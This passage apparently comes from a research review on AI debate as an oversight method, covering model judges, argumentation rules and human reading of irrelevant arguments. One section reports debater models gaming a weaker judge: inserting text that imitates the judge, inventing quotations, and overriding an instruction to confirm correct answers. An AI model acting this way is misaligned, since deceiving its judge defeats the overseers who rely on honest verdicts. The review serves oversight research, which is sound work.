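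The annotations are better evidence, and they suggest that most excerpts stayed on topic. At most 21% went off topic, because the label given to those excerpts also covers other failures. However, the annotators saw only two turns from each discussion, so they could have missed a gradual change of subject.

### How well models judge debates

Pointing out that an argument is irrelevant helps a debater only if the judge understands the point. Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (*Debatable Intelligence*, 2025) tested 23 models on 631 debate speeches averaging 614 words. People wrote some of the speeches, and older computer systems produced or assembled the rest. Fifteen experienced annotators had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech in support of the topic.

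Some models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to text written by machines. Qwen-72B gave speeches by GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average, so it doesn't seem to have given high scores to text that was fluent but made no sense. Five strong judges also rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters, but no human annotators checked this.

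The single score does not measure relevance separately, though one judge, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes mentions it in its explanations, along with coherence and persuasiveness. Most of the topics are also recommendations, such as "We should further exploit genetic engineering". The constructed answer would be fully relevant if the topic were "We should adopt the congestion charge". A judge could therefore do well on this test without having to tell a forecast from a recommendation.

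Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, took debates that researchers had already drawn as graphs of support and attack between arguments, removed the links, and asked four models to rank the arguments by strength. The correct ranking came from a formula that starts every argument at 0.5, then raises its score for each argument that supports it and lowers it for each one that attacks it. Strong supporters and attackers change the score more than weak ones.

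With simple instructions, the average correlation between the models' ranking and the formula's was only 0.11 on a collection of short debates. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. On the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the same method reached 0.43 for an act with 11 arguments, but only 0.33 and 0.28 for acts with 39 and 33 arguments. The models were already old in 2025 (GPT-4o was one of the better ones), so current models may do better.

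But even a perfect match with the formula would not show that a model can recognise irrelevance. An argument that nobody supports or attacks keeps its score of 0.5. If the opponents attack the consultant's crash data and ignore a remark about buses, the remark can rank above the data, although only the data are relevant to the forecast.

### From accuracy to training

Most experiments on judged debate measure whether the judge picks the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the passage under discussion, and that judges did better still when the debaters were optimised to persuade. In tasks where Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information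 as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reports that training debaters to win also made judges more accurate on reading questions, while training a single persuader with no opponent did not.

The 2026 results depend heavily on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) reports that debate beats *consultancy*, in which one model argues for one answer, only if the judge is above a certain level of ability. Carro and colleagues used 507 human judges and debates about unfamiliar technologies, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, and consultancy produced no improvement. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while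 Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

These figures do not show why the judges changed their minds. A judge can pick the right answer after reading irrelevant arguments for it, and none of these studies counted how often a debater pointed out irrelevance or how often the judge agreed.

In the training experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model called Alice solves a mathematics problem, a critic called Bob attacks the solution, and a weaker model judges whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of eight judge votes in its favour, and Bob gets the rest. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments made to look like the judge's own. With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at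 74.7% with Bob, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, which is what the designers of debate had hoped for. Bob also learned to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. One version of the instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode that instruction.

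Bob easily swayed a deliberately weakened judge by inventing quotations and falsely accusing Alice of misreading the question. That accusation is the closest these experiments come to a false charge of irrelevance. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable, though she also began to use capital letters and make accusations.

The researchers had to limit Bob's critiques to 150 words or fewer, because longer ones won almost every time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the same experiments, Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may also keep Bob from explaining subtle flaws. They are less worried about Bob's honesty, because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. That makes sense if the aim is to improve Alice, but someone who wants to read the debate itself needs both sides to address the question.

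### Rules that argumentation theory suggests

Pragma-dialectics and Walton's work suggest four rules for keeping a debate on the issue. Researchers have tried parts of them, usually for other reasons.

| Rule | Applied to the congestion charge | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed standpoint | One side maintains throughout that deaths will fall within three years, and the other that they will not | Carro and colleagues held each debater to one general stance, but did not compare debates with and without the rule |
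| An explicit burden of proof | Each side must give evidence about deaths, and refuting the other side is not enough | Kenton and colleagues let the critic win by casting doubt, but did not vary the burden |
| A right to challenge relevance | Either side can ask what a passage shows about deaths | Barnes and Christiano's meta-debate, with human debaters |
| A ruling by the judge | The judge decides at once whether the passage counts | No published test appears to exist |

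A *fixed standpoint* stops a debater from retreating from "will reduce deaths" to "could make streets safer". Carro and colleagues adopted it because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and defend it in different words. It does little to prevent delay, since a debater can support the same forecast throughout and still spend every turn discussing buses. It also leads to some frivolous complaints, because an opponent can call any change of wording a change of position. Recording the standpoint in one sentence before the debate would make such complaints easy to check.

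An *explicit burden of proof* penalizes delay by anyone who has to prove something. A consultant who reaches the final turn without evidence about deaths has failed. Delay can still help an opponent who only has to cast doubt and can keep asking "How do you know?" until time runs out. Limiting the number of questions would help, as would recursion payments. When both sides make a forecast, the judge also needs to be able to find that neither side has proved its forecast. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws worked no better than training without a critic. But those experiments used mathematics problems, which have a correct answer, and "neither" may be a more useful verdict on a forecast.

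A *right to challenge relevance* deals directly with irrelevant passages, but debaters could easily abuse it, as experience in competitive debating suggests. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends borrowing rules from American policy debate, where teams can argue that their opponents' proposal falls outside the set topic. A commenter on the post calls these disputes "ridiculous" but still thinks the format is a good model. A commenter on Barnes and colleagues' experiments predicted that a debater who is losing on some point will start to argue that the point is irrelevant.

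Such challenges could stay short if, as in Walton and Macagno's courtroom example, the challenged side stated in a sentence or two how the passage bears on the question and proved it later. "I will come to that later" is an acceptable answer only if the judge gives the passage no weight until that link is stated. The exchange could take place outside the main transcript, like cross-examination in Barnes and Christiano's rules, so that it takes up little of the judge's attention.

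A *ruling by the judge* stops the two sides from arguing about relevance indefinitely, but its value depends on how often the judge is right. A penalty for failed challenges can discourage frivolous ones. Suppose a debater gains g points if the judge upholds a challenge and loses c points if the judge rejects it, and let p be the probability that the judge upholds it. Making the challenge pays on average if

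p × g > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently c/g < p/(1 − p)

The penalty should be small enough that sound challenges still benefit the debater who makes them, and large enough that frivolous ones don't. The error rates of two model judges in the Touché debates roughly indicate this range. Those judges decided whether a reply fitted the conversation and opposed the user, which is not quite the same task as ruling on a challenge. In the table, a reply that failed this test counts as one that deserves a challenge.

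| Judge | Upholds a sound challenge | Upholds a frivolous challenge | Suitable penalty, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 3% | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Small Llama model | 59% | 26% | 0.34 to 1.44 |

The penalty ranges that work for the two judges don't overlap. A penalty of 0.2 would work with GPT-4.1 but would make frivolous challenges profitable with the Llama judge. A penalty of 0.5 would work with the Llama judge, but GPT-4.1 misses so many real faults that honest debaters would stop making challenges. Designers therefore have to measure the judge's errors before setting the penalty. If the judge upholds sound and frivolous challenges equally often, no penalty will discourage the frivolous ones without also discouraging the sound ones.

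Training could also change these rates. A debater that earned points for upheld challenges would learn to persuade the judge that good replies were irrelevant, which the Touché systems were not trying to do. The designers would need to measure the rates again during training, using passages that people had already marked as relevant or irrelevant. If the judge began to uphold more challenges against the relevant passages, the debaters would probably be learning to win undeserved rulings.

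## Whether readers notice irrelevance, and how to grade persuasive text

In a debate, an opponent can point out that an argument is irrelevant, but someone reading a finished answer usually has to notice this alone. In experiments, people reject many unreasonable moves in an argument when asked to judge them, but they are much worse at noticing that a speaker has answered a different question when their attention is on something else. A text can therefore persuade readers with irrelevant passages, and a grader who measures only persuasion will reward those passages.

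### How ordinary readers judge broken rules

Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, report a long series of experiments on whether people untrained in argumentation agree with the pragma-dialectical rules. Most participants were Dutch secondary-school students. They read short invented dialogues, each with a brief description of the setting, and rated the last speaker's contribution from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Some dialogues contained a rule violation and others did not. The researchers worded the two kinds similarly and mixed in other fallacies so that participants could not rely on a repeated phrase.

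The table gives the mean ratings for moves that shift or evade the burden of proof and for sound moves in the same experiments.

| Move | With the violation | Sound moves |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a doubter to prove the opposite | 2.37 | 4.51 |
| Calling the standpoint self-evident | 3.04 | 4.68 |
| Guaranteeing it personally ("I promise you that...") | 3.29 | 5.18 |
| Asking for trust ("Take it from me that...") | 2.77 | 5.14 |
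| Wording it so that no counterexample can count against it | 2.68 | 4.76 |
| Refusing to defend one's own side when both sides have a standpoint | 2.72 | 5.68 |

The researchers have doubts about the fifth result because the dialogues may have been too unnatural.

*I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) describes the experiment behind the last row, in which 70 students rated 32 dialogues. In one dialogue, Eric wants to raise the speed limit to 150 kilometres an hour and Peter wants to leave it at 120. Eric asks why, and Peter replies that Eric should explain first. Participants were a little more lenient when the speaker was defending the status quo, as Peter was (3.48), or a common belief (3.45). They also accepted some refusals, giving a mean rating of 5.28 when someone accused of cheating by their partner refused to prove their innocence. The participants were therefore judging who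 owed a reason, rather than simply disliking unhelpful replies.

People could often recognise a fault without being able to name the rule it broke. According to *The Opening Stage*, the book's chapter on these experiments, about three-quarters of the participants who had to explain their ratings could say what was wrong with shifting the burden of proof. When a speaker had personally guaranteed a standpoint, nobody stated the rule, but 76% of the comments that the researchers could interpret showed an understanding of the problem. One participant commented that a manager who promises an economic recovery can't control the economy. An evaluator who uses untrained readers should therefore ask them what is wrong with a passage and have someone else classify the fault.

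None of these experiments tested irrelevant argumentation. Six of the ten rules cover the stage at which the parties give their reasons. Van Eemeren and colleagues thought it impractical to test them all, so they chose the rule about argument schemes and left out the relevance rule. In their example of irrelevance, which no participant rated, someone argues that alcohol is ruining amateur sport in the Netherlands and offers as proof only that 85% of sports canteens sell it.

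The closest test concerned arguments that treat the bad consequences of a claim as evidence that the claim is false. "The charge must reduce deaths, because it would be terrible if it didn't" makes the same kind of mistake. Participants clearly rejected one version of this fallacy, rating it 2.96, against 5.03 for sound arguments. But they could hardly distinguish another version, which resembles a proof by contradiction, from genuine proofs by contradiction (3.92 against 4.39). This suggests that readers may also miss irrelevance, since in both cases they have to check whether a point that sounds important bears on the truth of the claim.

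The dialogues were also only a few lines long, and the participants knew which contribution to judge. To test whether this mattered, van Eemeren and colleagues asked 100 college students to rate real letters to newspapers, some containing personal attacks. Half the students saw the unreasonable passage marked. The marking made no significant difference, so the students seem to have found the attacks by themselves. But the letters were short, and an insult such as "she doesn't have a brain" is much easier to find than a missing link between buses and road deaths.

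### Listeners who miss a change of question

In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) tested something closer to the fault in the constructed answer on the congestion charge. Participants in four studies watched or heard a mock political debate in which the second speaker always gave the same answer, about the need for universal health care. The question before it was about health care in the honest version and illegal drug use in the *dodge*. Participants then had to pick the original question from a list of four: education, health care, drugs or the War on Terror.

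| Condition | Recalled the question after an honest answer | Recalled the question after a dodge |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: no particular goal | 88% | 39% |
| Study 1: decide whether you like the speakers | 78% | 25% |
| Study 1: check whether the speakers answer the question | not given | 69% |
| Study 2: audio only | 82% | 54% |
| Study 3: video | 84% | 67% |
| Study 4: question not on screen | 85% | 39% |
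| Study 4: question on screen during the answer | 95% | 88% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In Study 1, 40% of the participants who saw the dodge said that the question had been about health care, so many of those who chose wrongly believed that the speaker had stayed on topic. The answer itself was clear, since 94% of a separate group who read it on paper correctly matched it to the question about health care.

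Study 2 added a cruder dodge, in which the speaker gave the health care answer to a question about the War on Terror. With this dodge, recall was 70% and participants thought less of the speaker. Their ratings of the speaker's honesty, ability, likeability and trustworthiness averaged 2.75 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.28 after the subtle dodge and 3.46 after the honest answer. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance, so the subtle dodge did not clearly lower the ratings.

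In Study 3, the speaker answered the right question in the same words but with added pauses and "um"s. Participants remembered the question just as well as when the speaker was fluent, but their average rating of the speaker fell from 3.31 to 2.78, below the 3.24 given to a fluent speaker who dodged the question. The same preference for fluency over relevance would be a serious problem in the data used to train reward models, since language models rarely write clumsily.

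Keeping the question on screen more than doubled recall of it after a dodge, from 39% to 88%. This is a very easy remedy, but the studies measured whether people remembered the question, not whether they noticed that the answer didn't fit it. Some participants in Study 4 may have remembered the question simply because they had looked at it for longer. Asking them directly whether the speaker had answered it would have shown whether they noticed the dodge.

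The size of the effect is also uncertain. All four studies used the same health care answer. Recall after the same subtle dodge ranged from 25% to 67%, even among participants who weren't told to check for an answer and didn't have the question on screen. A reader of a written answer can scroll back to the question, which a television viewer can't do. On the other hand, three thousand words take much longer to read than the speaker's answer took to hear, since it was only part of a four-minute clip.

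Broadcasters often shorten a question to a label such as "the economy". Rogers and Norton warn that this might make dodging easier, because many answers fit the label. An evaluation form headed "Congestion charge" would have the same weakness. The form should show the official's whole question, including road deaths and the three-year deadline, beside every page of the answer.

### Why irrelevant material persuades

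Irving Copi's textbook explains the appeal of such material by distinguishing two kinds of relevance. A premise is *logically relevant* if it gives a reason to think the conclusion true. It is *psychologically relevant* if it makes people more inclined to accept the conclusion, for example by arousing fear or pity. The premises in Copi's fallacies of relevance are logically irrelevant but persuade people because they are psychologically relevant. A moving account of a bereaved family may make a reader want the congestion charge to save lives, which may make the forecast easier to believe.

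In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed a theory about when this happens, called the *elaboration likelihood model*. "Elaboration" means thinking carefully about the content of a message. People who are motivated and able to do this are persuaded mainly by the merits of the arguments, which the model calls the central route. Tired, distracted or uninterested people rely more on simple cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are, which the model calls the peripheral route.

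In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo tested how the number and quality of arguments affect persuasion. Students read three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, for making all final-year students pass a comprehensive examination. Some believed that the examination might affect them, and others believed that it would be introduced only after they had left. Students who expected to have left agreed more after reading nine arguments than three, even if the arguments were weak. Those who might have to sit the examination paid more attention to quality, and extra weak arguments did not persuade them.

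A well-known experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, which Rogers and Norton also cite, fits this pattern. People waiting to use a photocopier often let a stranger go first when the stranger said "because I need to make a copy", which gave no reason for going first. This worked for small requests but not for large ones, when people presumably had more cause to think.

The model predicts that irrelevant paragraphs will help most with readers like the grader described earlier, who has fifty long answers to get through. It may also explain why telling participants to check for an answer improved their recall in Rogers and Norton's first study. But careful thought does not fully protect readers from irrelevance. Petty and Cacioppo sorted arguments into strong and weak by asking other people to think about the arguments and recording whether their thoughts were favourable. A "strong" argument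 in these experiments is therefore one that thoughtful people find convincing. If most of them overlook the gap between lighter traffic and fewer deaths, an argument with that gap will count as strong.

### What studies of model persuasion measure

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by language models. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. In between, most of them discussed the issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

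They also tested eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

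More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions designed to maximize persuasion, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. But the false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling a Llama model to invent information made it less accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

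These results don't show why more claims persuade people. The claims may contain good reasons, or people may respond to the number itself, as the students with nothing at stake did. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the claims they counted as "potentially relevant to their argument", but in their main results they don't report a rating of whether each claim bears on the statement. "The charge would raise money for buses" would count as one claim whether the statement was about adopting the charge or about road deaths.

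In the same study, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's mind, then used it to choose each reply from at least twelve candidates. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. If digressions had changed people's minds, the reward model would have scored them higher too.

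Questions with known answers are a better way to check whether persuasion leads people towards the truth. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for one of two answers. Quiz takers and human persuaders could both earn money by doing well.

| Persuader's aim | Chose Claude's answer | Chose the human persuader's answer |
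|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was better at persuading people of both right and wrong answers, with a larger advantage when it argued for wrong ones. An analysis of the wording suggests that the model may have succeeded partly by expressing more conviction. Conviction can be a reason to trust a speaker who is usually right, but in this experiment the persuader was as likely to be told to mislead as to argue for the right answer.

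Studies from 2026 measure other outcomes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models won people's agreement in 83% of trials and human persuaders in 65%. In one comparison, a record of helpful advice raised the models' success rate from 74% to 90% but barely changed the human persuaders' rate (50% and 51%). Some of this effect may be sensible, because a good record is indirect evidence that the next piece of advice is right. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that providing information changed people's attitudes but not their behaviour, such as whether they signed a petition. The effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, so graders have to specify which one they mean by "persuasive".

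None of these outcomes can separate good reasons from irrelevant ones. Suppose two answers each raise readers' average probability for T, the claim that the charge will reduce road deaths within three years, from 40% to 52%. One presents crash data from a similar city, and the other describes a bereaved family and praises the new buses. Measuring attitude change would not distinguish them, and neither would checking facts if the family and the buses are real. Even a quiz with correct answers has this limitation, because a confident tone can lead someone to the right answer.

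### Scoring relevance and effect separately

An evaluator can avoid this problem by having one group of people judge relevance and another group supply the change in attitude. For the official's question, the procedure would be as follows:

1. Write down T, and ask readers for its probability. Ask separately whether the city should adopt the charge, so that a change in one belief does not pass for a change in the other.
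2. Have several raters, who do not know how persuasive the text is, mark each passage as relevant to T, irrelevant or disputed. They should name the claim that each relevant passage supports.
3. Make a second version without the irrelevant passages, repairing the transitions and keeping any definitions that the remaining text needs.
4. Make a third version in which neutral text of the same length replaces the irrelevant passages. A description of how the city paints its road markings would do.
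5. Assign readers at random to one of these versions or to an unrelated text, and measure both beliefs before and after they read it.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| What people read | Average rise in the probability of T |
|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0 points |
| Full answer | 12 points |
| Irrelevant passages removed | 5 points |
| Irrelevant passages replaced with neutral text | 6 points |

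Removing the irrelevant passages takes away 7 of the 12 points. Replacing them with neutral text restores 1 point, which is the effect of length, so the other 6 come from the content of the irrelevant passages. An evaluator who saw only the first two rows would overestimate the effect of the answer's relevant reasons.

If removing the irrelevant passages did not change how persuasive the answer was, those passages would be wasting readers' time but not misleading them. If the shorter version persuaded more people, the digressions would have been obscuring a good argument. In the constructed answer, removal would leave only paragraph B and perhaps C, and would probably eliminate any large effect on T.

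The experiment needs a fair number of readers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d points at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

n = 16 × (s / d)²

readers, where s is the standard deviation of the changes in belief. If s is 25 points, detecting a 6-point difference takes about 280 readers per version, and a 2-point difference takes 2,500. Testing one answer would also reveal little about a model in general, so the evaluator would have to repeat the experiment with many answers. That is affordable for an occasional study but not for scoring every answer during training.

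The persuasion experiments described above do not isolate passages in this way. Hackenburg and colleagues varied the model, its training and its instructions, and compared whole conversations. Removing a passage from a finished conversation would not work, because the user's next message may have been a response to it. But an evaluator could apply the procedure directly to the fixed 200-word messages that their experiments also included. Petty and Cacioppo's examination study is a closer precedent, since it varied the number and quality of the arguments in a text, although it did not sort them by relevance.

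An evaluator could also show half of the readers the exact question beside the text. If the irrelevant passages add 6 points when the question is hidden and only 1 point when it is visible, they work mainly because readers lose track of the issue, and displaying the question beside the text would fix most of the problem. If the passages add 6 points in both cases, readers are accepting them as real evidence and will need an explanation of why they are irrelevant.

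The choice of raters can bias the result. In one of the Dutch experiments, people who agreed with a standpoint judged attacks on it less reasonable, whether or not the attacks broke a rule. Supporters of the congestion charge may be too quick to call an objection irrelevant. The evaluator should therefore recruit raters with different views of the charge and check whether their markings differ by view.

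A large effect after removal doesn't prove that the argument is good, because relevant claims can be false. A good answer should also sometimes lower the reader's probability of T, for example when the reader starts at 90% and the evidence is poor. The evaluator should therefore report relevance, accuracy and the change in belief separately, and not treat a bigger change as a better score.

### When feelings and personal details are relevant

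Under this design, raters may delete everything emotional or personal, even when it belongs in the argument. Van Eemeren and colleagues encountered this problem in their experiments, which included two appeals to pity as examples of a fallacy. In one, a student who has received a D complains of having spent more than a month on the paper. In the other, a councillor opposes demolishing a run-down district because of the old people who have lived there all their lives.

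Participants rated the student's complaint 4.16, about the middle of the scale. The two appeals averaged 4.78, which implies about 5.4 for the councillor's. The researchers concede that the councillor's remark could be a sound argument from consequences, since the effect on residents is one of the main things to consider in deciding whether to demolish the district. The time the student spent, however, has no bearing on the quality of the paper, even if the teacher feels sorry for the student.

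Raters should therefore judge what a passage contributes to the issue and ignore its tone. A bereaved family's story is relevant to whether the city should adopt a charge that would prevent such deaths, because it shows how a death affects the people left behind. It provides almost no evidence about how many deaths the charge would prevent. If the family had lost someone to a driver speeding on a newly emptied road, the story would be somewhat relevant to forecasting that number, as one example of how the charge could fail.

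Personal details about a speaker need the same treatment. Relying on an expert is reasonable when the reader cannot check the evidence, as *The Opening Stage* points out, but the expertise has to be in the right field. A traffic engineer's record of accurate forecasts is relevant to T if the answer relies on the engineer's forecast. If the answer gives the crash data and the calculation in full, the engineer's record matters much less, and the engineer's popularity doesn't matter at all.

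Even careful raters will disagree about some passages. The evaluator can then run the experiment with two shortened versions, one with the disputed passages and one without them. Suppose the answer raises the probability of T by 9 points with the family's story and by 5 without it. The evaluator should report both figures, since the 4-point difference is the part of the effect that depends on whether the story is relevant.
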